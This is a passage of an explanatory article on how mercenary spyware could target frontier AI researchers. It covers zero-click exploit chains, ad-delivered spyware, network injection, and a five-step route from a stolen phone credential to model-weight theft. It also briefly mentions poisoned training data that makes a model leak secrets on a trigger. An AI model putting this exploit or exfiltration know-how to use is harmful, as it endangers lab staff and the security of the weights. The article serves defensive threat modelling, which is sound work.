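# Spyware threats to AI researchers and frontier lab staff

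## What are spyware, zero-click attacks and threat models?

Spyware is surveillance software installed on a phone or computer without the owner's knowledge. It collects messages, files, passwords and locations, and in many cases sound from the microphone, and sends them to whoever controls it. The companies that sell it to governments promote it as a tool against crime and terrorism, but researchers have repeatedly found it on the phones of journalists, opposition politicians and human rights workers. People who develop and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer group of potential targets. They use the same phones as everyone else, and some of them know things that a foreign government would work hard to learn.

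### Who makes the software, and for whom

Mercenary spyware is surveillance software that a company develops and sells to governments. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group. Others include Graphite, from Paragon, and Predator, from Intellexa. *Buying Spying* (2024), a report by Google's Threat Analysis Group, describes how vendor and customer divide the work. The vendor supplies the spyware, a means of getting it onto the phone, and the servers that control it. The government chooses the target, sends any bait the attack needs, and reads the data the spyware collects.

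The word "mercenary" describes a business model and is a poor guide to how sophisticated a spyware attack will be. Apple, which warns users when it detects mercenary spyware attacks, says they cost millions of dollars and reach a very small number of people. That is true of the most sophisticated attacks, but others are simpler. *UltraMob* (2026), by the Italian association Osservatorio Nessuno, analyzes previously unknown spyware for Android phones and iPhones. The spyware reached users in Italy through phishing (deceptive messages), using web addresses that included the names of mobile operators such as Vodafone and TIM. The iPhone version was still available in Apple's own App Store when the association discovered it. The association traced part of the infrastructure to Robco SpA, an Italian vendor nobody had publicly identified before.

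Some states build their own spyware. CERT-FR's *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (2025), a survey from the incident-response team of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, names China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates as countries where state services and domestic contractors develop phone spyware solely for the state. This takes a lot of money and skilled labour, and governments usually justify it on grounds of sovereignty. Some states that have their own tools also use commercial products because these make it harder to work out who was behind an operation.

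Google's Threat Analysis Group, in *Countering hack-for-hire groups*, explains that a spyware vendor generally sells a capability for the customer to operate, while a hack-for-hire firm breaks into the accounts itself and delivers the data. The client need not be a state. BellTroX, an Indian company that presented itself as an ethical hacking business, is believed to have worked mostly for Western companies that wanted to spy on competitors. CERT-FR cites a figure of more than 13,000 BellTroX targets between 2013 and 2020.

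Criminals use ordinary malware to make money by stealing bank logins, card data or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and they seldom care who the victim is. Private individuals use a related product, stalkerware, to track a partner or relative, and they usually need physical access to the phone to install it.

These categories describe who makes and buys spyware, but the same tool is sometimes used across categories. In 2024, attackers reportedly used two criminal tools, Hydra and CraxsRat, against people in Ukraine who were probably soldiers, targets that analysts associate with Russian state interests. CERT-FR could not establish how the attackers had obtained the tools. Finding cheap, common malware on a researcher's phone would therefore not prove that the attacker was an ordinary criminal.

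### How the parts of an attack fit together

Phones run each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' data unless the user grants permission. This should make spyware very difficult. Google's Threat Analysis Group points out that without sandboxes, any downloaded game could read all of the owner's messages. Spyware that asked for permission would reveal itself, so the attacker has to break out of the sandbox instead.

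To do that the attacker needs vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the phone's software or hardware, and exploits, which are ways of using them. A single flaw is rarely enough. An exploit chain uses several in sequence, typically in three steps:

- An exploit in, say, the browser or a messaging app lets the attacker run code on the phone, though only inside that app's sandbox.
- A sandbox escape gives the code access to more of the device.
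- A further exploit raises its privileges to the highest level, at which it can read everything and install software unseen.

The attacker then installs the implant, a program that stays on the device and collects data. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix, and a full exploit chain often contains three or four of them.

A spyware attack can be compared to a hotel burglary. Each guest room has its own lock, so someone who gets into one room can't simply walk into the next. A burglar enters room 12 through a delivery hatch that doesn't latch, a fault the lockmaker doesn't know about. He then goes through a loose panel into the staff corridor, where the cabinet holding the master key opens with a firm pull. With the key he can enter every room, and he leaves a recorder behind the front desk. The rooms are sandboxes, the unlatched hatch is a zero-day, the hatch,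 panel and cabinet together are the exploit chain, and the recorder is the implant.

A one-click attack works only if the target opens a link or file, while a zero-click attack requires no action from the target. Zero-click attacks often come through messaging apps, because the phone starts to process an incoming message or call before it displays anything. The usual advice about suspicious links doesn't help here, since more careful behavior by the owner would not have stopped the attack.

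A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that has no fix yet, while a zero-click attack requires no action from the target. The two properties are independent, though people often confuse them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* reported an infection across December 2025 and January 2026 through a zero-click exploit in iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The investigators believed that Apple had already fixed the flaw in iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If they are right, the phone was presumably running software at least eight months old, and an update would have stopped this attack even though the owner could neither see nor refuse it.

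### The four parts of a threat model

Nobody can guard everything against everyone. EFF's *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group in the United States, calls the attempt "impractical and exhausting" and proposes that people begin by working out what they need to protect and from whom. The result is a threat model. The group's short glossary entry, EFF's *Threat model*, adds the question of how an adversary might get at the data. Put together, this gives four parts:

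- the asset, meaning the thing worth protecting;
- the attacker who might want it;
- the route by which that attacker could reach it;
- the consequence if the attacker succeeds.

The likelihood of a threat is a separate judgement, made after the four parts are written down. In EFF's example, a building might collapse in Stockholm or in San Francisco, but only the San Franciscan has much reason to plan for earthquakes. An adversary may also be able to do something it is unlikely to do. A phone company can see all of a customer's call records, but it will almost certainly never post them online to embarrass him. It makes sense to ask how much trouble a defence is worth only after weighing these things.

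The Moroccan investigative journalist Omar Radi is a useful person to try this on, because evidence exists for every part.

His assets were the identities of his sources and what they told him. Forbidden Stories' *How did Morocco become addicted to tracking down its opponents with spyware* describes how he switched off his phone when he met them and hung up on callers when he thought someone was listening.

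According to a 2026 Amnesty International investigation, the attacker was Morocco's domestic intelligence agency, the DGST. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports that Amnesty relied on a former DGST employee, forensic analysis, leaked surveillance data and interviews with targets. Moroccan authorities have previously denied using spyware against citizens, and the interior ministry did not respond to CPJ's request for comment.

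Amnesty had examined Radi's phone years earlier and found several "network injection" attacks during 2019, according to *Moroccan Journalist Targeted by Israeli Spyware, Amnesty International Reports*. In this type of attack, someone who can intercept the phone's mobile traffic redirects it to infect the phone with Pegasus. OCCRP's *Morocco Hacked Journalist's Phone* (2020) describes two ways to intercept the traffic, either through the target's mobile carrier or with a rogue phone mast that the attacker moves within range.

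Amnesty reported that material probably gathered through this surveillance went to pro-government media, which used it in smear campaigns against journalists and human rights defenders. Another Moroccan journalist, Hicham Mansouri, told Amnesty that years of being watched had led him to censor himself.

This threat model shows a risk that Radi's good habits could not remove. Switching off a phone keeps it from overhearing a meeting but doesn't protect the messages and contacts already stored on it. When one method yielded little, the agency also tried others. A former agent told Forbidden Stories that Radi was so careful that the agency had to "go further". Microphones were reportedly hidden in his apartment as well, which a threat model listing only phone attacks would have missed.

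One of the four entries may also stay blank. Galina Timchenko, who runs the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, learned in 2023 that Pegasus had been on her phone for weeks, and the country responsible remains unclear. Other people often have more to lose from a phone's contents than its owner does. Timchenko told Google's Threat Analysis Group that she became afraid only when she realised that the attackers could see her friends, colleagues and partners.

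### The people around frontier AI

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, step by step until the model performs well. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without the lab's permission or monitoring.

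Model weights are the obvious asset, but they are stored on servers and are far too large to keep on an employee's phone. Much other valuable information is in employees' messages, documents and memories, including unpublished training methods, test results on what a model could do in the wrong hands, and known weaknesses in its safeguards. Engineers and researchers hold this kind of information, as do executives, security staff and the assistants who manage their calendars.

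People outside the labs also hold much of this sensitive information. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, may test a model before its public release. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute do similar work. Academics who discover a way around a model's safeguards often tell the developer privately and publish later, so for a while they hold a working method for misuse. Contractors label data, probe for weaknesses or maintain systems. A lab can give its employees locked-down laptops and pay people to watch for intruders, while a doctoral student with the same secret may rely on a personal phone and a university email account.

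### Why the known cases come from civil society

Almost everything the public knows about individual spyware infections comes from a few organisations that examine phones for people who could not otherwise afford it. These include the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto; Amnesty International's Security Lab; and Access Now, a nonprofit with a round-the-clock helpline to which Apple refers the users it warns. *Apple threat notifications* (2024), by Amnesty International's Security Lab, offers forensic support to members of civil society, and Osservatorio Nessuno's UltraMob analysis opens with an invitation to worried activists and journalists, but neither offer is intended for engineers at technology companies.

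Several things have to happen before a spyware case becomes public. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) began with a warning from Apple, which the activist took seriously. The Citizen Lab and the SHARE Foundation, a group that supports people in Serbia who receive such warnings, then found traces of the spyware on the phone. The activist agreed to publication but not to being named, and the researchers withheld the exact date of infection. SHARE had documented at least 14 such warnings in Serbia, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, forensic work on the others was still under way when this case was published.

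Disclosing an infection can also hurt the victim. Carlos Dada, director of the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, revealed in January 2022 that Pegasus had infected his phone and those of 21 colleagues. "We lost all our sources the day we published," he told Google's Threat Analysis Group. El Faro accepted that loss because it felt an obligation to speak for victims who were less likely to be heard. A company that could lose customers, investors and its reputation for security has the same reason to stay silent, without a comparable reason to disclose an infection.

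Companies are certainly among the targets. CERT-FR reports that over three years ANSSI handled several cases of compromised phones belonging to senior officials or to executive committee members of companies in strategic sectors. Most of the phones were personal devices. CERT-FR doesn't name the victims or the companies. If the executives had been reporters, there would probably be a public page on each case with dates and technical findings.

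Governments do sometimes disclose spyware use. In June 2025, an Italian parliamentary report established that the country's intelligence services had used Graphite against two members of Mediterranea Saving Humans, a sea-rescue organisation. But the victims were again from civil society, and the Citizen Lab had already brought the case to light. The Citizen Lab is often the publisher even when the victim is a politician. Its *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) revealed that the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a former member of that parliament, had been infected with Pegasus while he served on its committee investigating spyware.

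The skew limits what anyone can infer from the lack of published cases. An AI researcher who received a warning from Apple would most likely take the phone to their employer's security team, or to a forensic firm bound by confidentiality, and the findings would stay there. The absence of published infections at AI labs is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried, though it also gives no reason to think that anyone has succeeded.

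## How does spyware reach a device, and what can it take?

The published cases tend to involve journalists and activists, but the techniques are the same whoever owns the device. Spyware can arrive through a message that the phone processes automatically, a link, an advertisement, interference with the network, or physical access to the phone. These routes differ mostly in what the attacker needs beforehand. A message may require only a phone number and a very expensive exploit, while interference with the network requires help from a mobile operator or equipment near the target.

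### Messages that the phone opens by itself

To send a zero-click message, an attacker needs the phone number or email address linked to the target's messaging account. People share these freely, so the main obstacle is getting an exploit that works against the software version on the target's phone.

Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn* reports that in July and August 2020, government operatives used Pegasus spyware to hack 36 personal phones belonging to journalists, producers and other staff at the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera. The attack came through iMessage and required no action from the victims.

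By 2021, NSO Group had a new exploit for Apple devices. The Citizen Lab found it in a backup of a Saudi activist's phone, named it FORCEDENTRY and sent it to Apple, which released a fix on 13 September 2021. Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, then worked out how the exploit functioned and called it one of the most technically sophisticated the team had ever seen.

The attack began with a PDF whose file name ended in .gif, the usual ending for short looping animations. iMessage prepares such animations before it shows the user anything. The software that did this identified the format from the file's contents and ignored its name, so it processed the file as a PDF. This gave the attacker access to the phone's PDF software, which is far more complicated than anything an animation requires, without the target touching the phone.

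The next stage was to run code. The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, an old compression format for scanned pages of black-and-white text. Because of a flaw, Apple's decoder set aside too little memory, so part of the image overwrote whatever was next to it. Flaws like this are common, but to exploit one an attacker usually needs a script that can inspect the memory and adjust to what it finds, and JBIG2 has no scripting. NSO's engineers instead used JBIG2's operations for combining patches of black and white pixels as logic gates, the basic parts of a processor. They assembled more than 70,000 commands into a small working computer inside the image decoder, which did the searching and calculating that a script would otherwise have done.

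The attacker was still inside a sandbox at this point. To escape, the attacker used features of Apple's software that let one process pass expressions to another for evaluation, which allowed the attacker's instructions to run outside the sandbox. This step used no further memory errors, so the protections against memory corruption that phone makers spend a great deal of effort on have no effect on it. The chain could then load its remaining parts and infect the phone with Pegasus.

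Apple already had a defence against hostile messages called BlastDoor, a tightly restricted sandbox for processing incoming iMessages that it introduced with iOS 14 in 2020. But the animation step ran outside BlastDoor. Apple closed this path in iOS 15 by moving that step inside.

In April 2025 Apple warned a group of iPhone users about mercenary spyware. Two journalists in the group, Ciro Pellegrino of the Italian news outlet Fanpage and a prominent European journalist who asked not to be named, let the Citizen Lab examine their phones. In June the Citizen Lab published the first forensic confirmation of Paragon's Graphite spyware on iPhones.

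In January and early February 2025, the unnamed journalist's phone contacted a server that the researchers linked to Graphite. The phone's logs contained an iMessage account that the researchers believe was used to deliver a zero-click attack, and the same account appeared in the logs of Pellegrino's phone. Each spyware customer normally has its own infrastructure, so the researchers concluded that a single customer had targeted both journalists.

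The first phone was running iOS 18.2.1, and Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3.1, released in February. Unlike the student activist in Serbia, this journalist was attacked before a fix was available.

Graphite also reached Android phones through WhatsApp. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) describes how the attackers added a target to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF, which the phone processed automatically. The spyware loaded inside WhatsApp, then spread to other apps. Citizen Lab had mapped Paragon's servers after a tip, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said the details were pivotal to its own investigation. Messaging companies are well placed to catch these attacks because attackers have to send them through the companies' services.

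### Links

For a one-click attack, the attacker also needs an address to send a message to and enough knowledge of the target to write one they will open. The attacker must control a web server hosting an exploit that works in the target's browser.

Vendors try to keep these links away from anyone who might study them. According to Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* (2025), Intellexa delivers one-time links through end-to-end encrypted messaging apps. When fewer people see a link, researchers have a harder time capturing the exploit, and it stays useful longer. Careful targets are also at risk, because someone who opens a suspicious link once to check it may be infected, and an expert who examines the same link the next day may find nothing.

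Updating a device can still protect it from a malicious link if the flaw that the link exploits already has a fix. In November 2026 Confiant, an advertising security firm in New York, described a campaign called MoldyRoost, in which opening an ad's landing page is enough to compromise an iPhone that runs a vulnerable version of iOS. The owner has to follow the ad to that page, whereas in an operation that Confiant had helped to expose a month earlier, the ad only had to load.

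### Advertisements

Online advertising can deliver spyware because it can already recognise individual devices. Websites and apps usually auction their ad space in less than a second. According to iTnews, bidders receive details of the device, including its internet (IP) address and its advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. The IP address gives a rough location and can reveal which organisation's network the device is using.

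A bidder can collect this information without winning the auction. EFF estimates that hundreds of billions of bid requests go out each day, and each may reach thousands of buyers. The US Federal Trade Commission found that one data broker, Mobilewalla, gathered precise locations from auctions without placing any ads. Mobilewalla had data on more than a billion people, and an estimated 60% of it came directly from auctions.

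On 15 October 2026, the Citizen Lab and Confiant published parallel investigations of Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an ordinary advertising business. The Citizen Lab calls the company's technique "AdFection" and describes the case as the first publicly confirmed use of targeted ads to deliver zero-click mercenary spyware.

Discover-Tech's customers used a control panel named Controlium. Clubic's *Derrière cette société certifiée par Google se cachait une machine à logiciels* reports that customers could choose targets by advertising ID, cookie or IP address, and limit a campaign to particular countries. Discover-Tech then bid for ad space on those devices. Its ads carried a small program that contacted the company's servers whenever an ad loaded, which could happen in the background without the ad appearing on the screen. On most devices nothing further happened,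 but if the device belonged to a chosen target, the server sent back code that could exploit the browser or app and infect the device.

The attacker therefore has to know which device belongs to the target. Daily Sabah reports that a related group, which the Citizen Lab calls Dark Cartographer, exploited weaknesses at mobile operators to match advertising identities with phone numbers on a large scale. An organisation's IP addresses may be even easier to find, but they point to everyone on the network rather than one person. The attacker also needs access to the ad exchanges. Discover-Tech had this access openly. Google and the industry body IAB Europe had both listed it as a certified or approved vendor since 2020, but have now removed it.

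The confirmed victims were again at Al Jazeera. Some of its journalists noticed in 2024 that their devices were behaving strangely and went to the Citizen Lab, according to TechRadar's *Just when we thought targeted ads couldn't get any worse*. Clubic reports that, in the broadcaster's network logs, a device contacted Discover-Tech's servers as an ad loaded, then contacted a server that assessed the device, and finally began to exchange data with a command server. The investigators counted at least 45 devices at Al Jazeera that received spyware this way in 2024 and 2025. They extracted a file from one Windows computer and identified it with high confidence as a recent version of the spyware made by Candiru, an Israeli vendor now called Integrity Labs.

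ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* refers to infected phones, but the 45 devices were apparently Windows computers, according to *Der Trojaner kam per Online-Werbung* from the German outlet netzpolitik.org. This is consistent with Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*, which describes Candiru's main product as modular malware for Windows. Phones may have been at risk too. ITPro reports that Discover-Tech's platform has links to Bindecy, a company that specialises in zero-click exploits for mobile devices, though these links are not evidence that an ad infected a phone.

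From March to June 2026, Discover-Tech made 3.77 billion bids for ad space and won about 442 million, or roughly 12%. Its ads appeared on 120,768 websites and in 75,373 mobile apps, including Duolingo, Viber and Truecaller. According to Clubic, none of the apparent wins led to a recorded purchase or app installation, which would be disastrous for a real advertising business. The wins average about 3.6 million a day, but Confiant estimated at least 10 million ads a day, so the Citizen Lab was probably right to warn that its data covered only part of the activity.

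Discover-Tech's ads reached networks belonging to NATO, the United Nations and dozens of government agencies. They also reached the networks of Nvidia, Arm, Broadcom, Micron and Sandisk, whose products include processors, memory and storage for AI computing. The ads' presence on these networks doesn't establish that a customer had targeted anyone at the companies or that spyware reached their devices. With hundreds of millions of ads in circulation, some would appear on almost any large network, if only because a visitor opened a free app on the office Wi-Fi.

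Confiant's findings are consistent with this. It said the ads it could connect to Candiru were a tiny fraction of Discover-Tech's activity. It saw devices handed over to Candiru's systems in only nine countries, and Belgium accounted for 56% of that traffic. The Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation, whose networks also appear in the data, said it had found no impact on its facilities, systems or information.

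The chip companies still have a reason to check their logs. The Citizen Lab assesses that each ad led "at minimum" to profiling of the device. Discover-Tech could therefore have learned which devices connected from a company's network, and a customer might later have picked a target from among them. Daily Sabah reports that the ads also routinely collected session cookies and login tokens from the websites they ran on. Browsers normally keep one site's cookies away from other sites, so an ad on a news page could expose the reader's account with the news site but should not expose their work account.

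Intellexa, the company behind Predator, has a similar product called Aladdin. According to internal documents described in CyberInsider's *Intellexa Predator spyware infects phones via ads and 2G exploits*, Aladdin selects targets by public IP address or advertising identifier and sends them an ad containing an exploit. Viewing the ad is supposed to be enough to infect the phone. Malwarebytes reports that analysts believe Aladdin is still operational and that Intellexa is developing it further.

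The evidence for Aladdin is weaker than the evidence from Al Jazeera, where investigators had the victims' network logs and a sample of the spyware. The leaked documents show the system's design and how Intellexa intended it to work, but they don't identify anyone it infected. Amnesty International's *Predator Files* (2023) cautions that marketing material in this industry often overstates how well the products work. AdFection makes the claims about Aladdin easier to believe, because a different company has now used the same idea against real people.

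Ad blocking helps against both, but only if it covers the whole device. A browser's ad blocker has no effect inside other mobile apps, and about 76.7% of Discover-Tech's bids were for ad space in mobile apps.

### Interference with the network

Network injection, the method used against Omar Radi, requires control of part of the path between the device and the internet. The attacker also has to identify the target's connection, which a carrier can already do. The method is therefore much easier for a government to use inside its own borders than abroad.

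Governments can buy equipment that adds spyware to a legitimate program while someone is downloading it. CyberScoop describes one such system, FinFly ISP, which is sold by the spyware vendor FinFisher and installed at an internet provider. Leaked documents indicated sales to the governments of Mongolia and Turkmenistan and at least one other customer. In Egypt, where FinFisher's spyware spread through a local provider, researchers knew of fewer than 30 victims.

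Ordinary network equipment can serve the same purpose. Network operators use Sandvine's PacketLogic devices to inspect and manage traffic. The University of Toronto reported Citizen Lab findings that these devices had apparently redirected users in Turkey, Syria and Egypt to malicious content without their knowledge.

This route has narrowed since then because most websites now encrypt their traffic, and equipment on the path can't quietly rewrite a page it can't read. But an attacker needs only one unencrypted request, perhaps to a neglected website or from an old app, to redirect the browser.

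An attacker who controls a network can also monitor people without touching their phones. The Citizen Lab uncovered two campaigns that tracked people's locations through the signalling connections between mobile operators around the world. This tracking needs no implant, so examining the phone would not reveal it.

### Physical possession

An attacker who has physical access to a phone needs time and either the passcode or a tool that gets around the lock, but doesn't need the owner's number or advertising ID. Police forces often have both such a tool and a legal reason to hold the phone.

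The Citizen Lab found that someone had used Cellebrite's forensic extraction tools on the Samsung phone of the Kenyan opposition figure Boniface Mwangi while it was in police custody after his arrest in July 2025. Russian authorities used Cellebrite's tools on the phone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov, and a document they prepared confirms that the extraction helped his prosecution. The Citizen Lab also found that Russian authorities kept using the tools after Cellebrite had cancelled its contracts there, which suggests that a vendor has limited control over its tools after selling them.

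Extraction tools copy what is on the phone at that moment, which may include years of messages, while an implant keeps sending new data. Someone who has the phone unlocked can also install an implant, as people who use stalkerware do. Unlike victims of the other routes, the owner often knows the phone was out of their hands and can stop trusting it.

### What an implant can collect

Spyware products differ, but the following are within reach of the better ones:

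- **Messages and email.** The implant at Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025 took email and instant messages from a wide range of services.
- **Sound and pictures.** The logs that the Citizen Lab examined after the 2020 attacks indicated that Pegasus could record the room through the microphone, record encrypted calls and take photographs.
- **Location**, both current and past, where the phone has kept a history.
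- **Files and documents.** In the case of Stelios Kouloglou, the former member of the European Parliament, the Citizen Lab found that the attackers could have had access to confidential documents and committee deliberations.
- **Whatever the owner types or looks at.** Candiru's spyware captured keystrokes and took screenshots while the journalists worked.
- **Saved passwords and session tokens.** A session token is the stored proof that a user has logged in, and a browser often keeps it as a cookie. Whoever copies it may be able to enter the account without the password.

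A compromised phone can record a meeting through its microphone from a table or a jacket pocket. The recording can include colleagues whose own phones are uninfected and people who have never exchanged a message with the phone's owner.

An attacker with a valid session token can read the account it belongs to from another computer, so documents that were never stored on the phone may be exposed too. Removing the spyware doesn't cancel the token, which may keep working until it expires or someone ends the session from the account's settings.

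### Why encryption does not help

End-to-end encryption protects a message from eavesdroppers on the network and intruders at the messaging company while it travels. The sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so the company that carries it sees unreadable data.

Spyware on a phone can collect encrypted messages without breaking the encryption, because the text is readable on the sender's phone before it is sent and on the recipient's phone after it arrives. It can also record encrypted calls by capturing the sound as it passes through the phone's microphone and speaker.

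A compromised phone at either end is enough to expose a conversation, and neither person can check from inside the chat whether the other's phone is secure. Disappearing messages reduce the history an intruder finds on first gaining access, but they do little against spyware that is already running, which can copy each message as it arrives.

### Why a restart may remove the implant, and why that is not enough

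Many phone implants disappear when the phone restarts. A modern phone checks at start-up that its system software carries the maker's digital signature, and altered software would fail the check. To survive a restart, an implant usually needs an additional exploit against the start-up process. It also has to leave files in storage, where an investigator might find them.

A spyware customer with a working zero-click exploit often doesn't need an implant that survives a restart. The implant runs in the phone's temporary memory, and if a restart wipes it, the customer sends the malicious message again. In Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones at the security company Kaspersky, the timelines of several phones suggested that they were reinfected after restarts.

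Restarting a phone regularly is still worth the small effort because it ends any collection under way. If the attacker then reinfects the phone, Apple, Google or a messaging company gets another chance to notice the exploit. But a restart doesn't fix the flaw that let the spyware in, so the phone may be infected again within hours. It also can't recover the messages, passwords and session tokens that the attacker has already copied.

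Spyware on a laptop can be set to run again whenever the computer starts. Microsoft found this when it analysed Candiru's Windows spyware in 2021, so switching off an infected laptop might well have stopped the spyware only temporarily.

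## What could an intruder gain from the phone of someone at an AI lab?

An implant on the phone of someone who works on frontier AI could bring an intruder closer to four kinds of asset:

- **Model weights**, which aren't on the phone, though the phone may hold something that leads towards them.
- **Algorithmic insights**, the know-how for building better models. People discuss these in messages, documents and meetings every working day.
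- **Safety-relevant knowledge**, meaning unpublished information on a model's dangerous abilities, the weaknesses of its safeguards, or the security around it.
- **Credentials and contacts**, which open further accounts and lead to further people.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US policy research organisation RAND, examines how an attacker might steal a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same method to the theft of know-how.

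### Why weights do not leave through a phone

Anyone who wants to reproduce a frontier model needs the computing power, the data and the research that went into it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Someone who steals the weights gets a copy the developer can't take back, and needs only the hardware to run it and a description of the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

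The size of the file gives some protection. Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is 10¹² bytes, or about 1 terabyte (TB), which is 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that uploads 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) a second would need 8 × 10⁵ seconds, a little over nine days. The same connection could send other valuable things almost at once:

| What the intruder copies | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
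|---|---|---|
| Weights: one trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 TB | 9.3 days |
| One hour of speech, compressed to 16 kilobits a second | 7.2 MB | 6 seconds |
| A training program: 50,000 lines of 40 characters | 2 MB | 1.6 seconds |
| A description of a training method, about 500 words | 3 KB | 2.4 milliseconds |

An intruder with access to the weights would have no reason to send them through a phone, because data centres have much faster connections. At 10 gigabits a second, the same file would transfer in about 13 minutes. So the weights' size protects them only if the lab limits or monitors what leaves its servers. RAND claims only that large files make theft "easier to monitor or prevent".

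### The path from a phone to a weight server

To get from a phone to the weights, an intruder has to pass through several other systems. One plausible route has five steps:

1. **Copy a credential from the phone.** The implant takes a password or session token for the owner's work account. This fails if the owner keeps work accounts off the phone, or if the token has expired or works only on the device that received it.
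2. **Enter the work account from another computer.** This fails if the login also requires a hardware key that the intruder doesn't have, or if the lab admits only computers that it manages.
3. **Find someone or something with access to the weights.** The phone's owner may have no such access. The intruder can then search mail, chat and code for other people's keys, or write to a colleague in the owner's name. This fails if staff keep keys out of those places and the colleague checks the request in person.
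4. **Reach a machine that can read the weight files.** Most people who use a model at work need its answers and never need the file. The lab can therefore give them an interface that runs the model but can't hand over the weights, and an intruder with their login gets no further than they do.
5. **Copy the file out.** This fails if the servers cap outgoing data, or if someone notices the transfer and stops it in time.

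The search in the third step could plausibly succeed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to the code-hosting service GitHub contain unprotected passwords or keys. They also list several major breaches in which attackers used limited access to obtain further credentials, including one at the password manager LastPass.

How many steps remain depends on whose phone it is. An engineer who maintains the weight servers may have credentials that let an intruder skip to the fourth step, while a policy researcher at the same lab may have nothing that gets the intruder past the second. The lab has several chances to stop the intruder, but if it gives every employee broad access, one stolen login can defeat more than one of its defences.

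### Why an insight can leave through a phone

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems, for example in efficiency or performance. Some concern initial training, such as a better way to filter data. Some are applied after it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a trained model using people's judgements of its answers. Others make finished models cheaper to run or improve their output. The definition excludes model weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

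An insight is easier to protect if it is large and complicated, if few people need it for their work, and if outsiders can't infer it from the finished product. The same training recipe may be in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, so securing the code doesn't stop a developer from explaining the recipe in conversation. A thief will also care whether the insight works on other models and how long it will stay ahead of competitors' own discoveries, which may be only weeks.

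Size protects code less than it protects model weights. Nobody can memorise a program of 50,000 lines, but the table shows that an intruder with a login to the code repository could copy it in seconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Experts they consulted said an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

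Research insights are valuable because they reduce the hardware a developer needs. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power for the same result. Unlike stolen weights, which provide one ready-to-use model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

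Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented company. Dr Chen, who works on training data, asks a colleague how the company's new training recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who compromises the laptop, or any account with access to the channel, gets a method that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. The example also applies to phones, since spyware can take a screenshot if Chen reads the channel on hers.

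So for weights a compromised phone is at most a stepping stone, but for an insight it can be the whole theft.

A stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though they could sell it to someone who has them. The Chinese company DeepSeek's spending shows how much a developer needs besides the recipe. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A stolen recipe could still save a thief from having to repeat those earlier experiments, particularly if it comes with notes on what didn't work.

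### Why surveillance matters more for insights

The RAND analysis of insights draws on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and on follow-up work. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten through written worksheets, and the researchers also conducted eight longer interviews. The analysis lists 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways to obtain an insight.

The list builds on the earlier study of weights, which had 38 vectors according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote that study. All 38 carry over. The six new ones are:

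- surveillance from outside a building, for example with a long-range microphone or a camera pointed at a window;
- surveillance from inside, with a hidden recording device;
- shoulder surfing, which means reading someone's screen in person;
- elicitation, a conversation steered so that the other person gives something away without noticing;
- former employees, who take what they know with them;
- poisoned training data that makes a model copy out secrets when a particular trigger appears.

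Three of the six are ways of watching or listening. They matter little for stealing weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to read aloud. An overheard conversation could help a thief steal weights only as one step in a longer operation, perhaps by revealing a password, but it may be all a thief needs to steal an insight.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place phone spyware under an older vector, surveillance through other devices, along with laptops, headsets, security cameras and conference-room equipment. It isn't among the six, but it becomes more important for the same reason.

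An infected phone also spares an intruder from having to get a microphone into the room, which used to be the hard part of bugging it. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and US intelligence didn't discover it until 1952. That operation depended on the embassy accepting the gift and hanging it on a wall. An employee with an infected phone carries a microphone into every meeting where phones are allowed. The recording may be poor if the phone is in a bag, and it will miss equations on the whiteboard, but researchers explaining a method to colleagues usually say the important part aloud.

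### Safety-relevant knowledge

Safety researchers and evaluators may know little about how a lab trains its models, but they hold another kind of information that is worth stealing:

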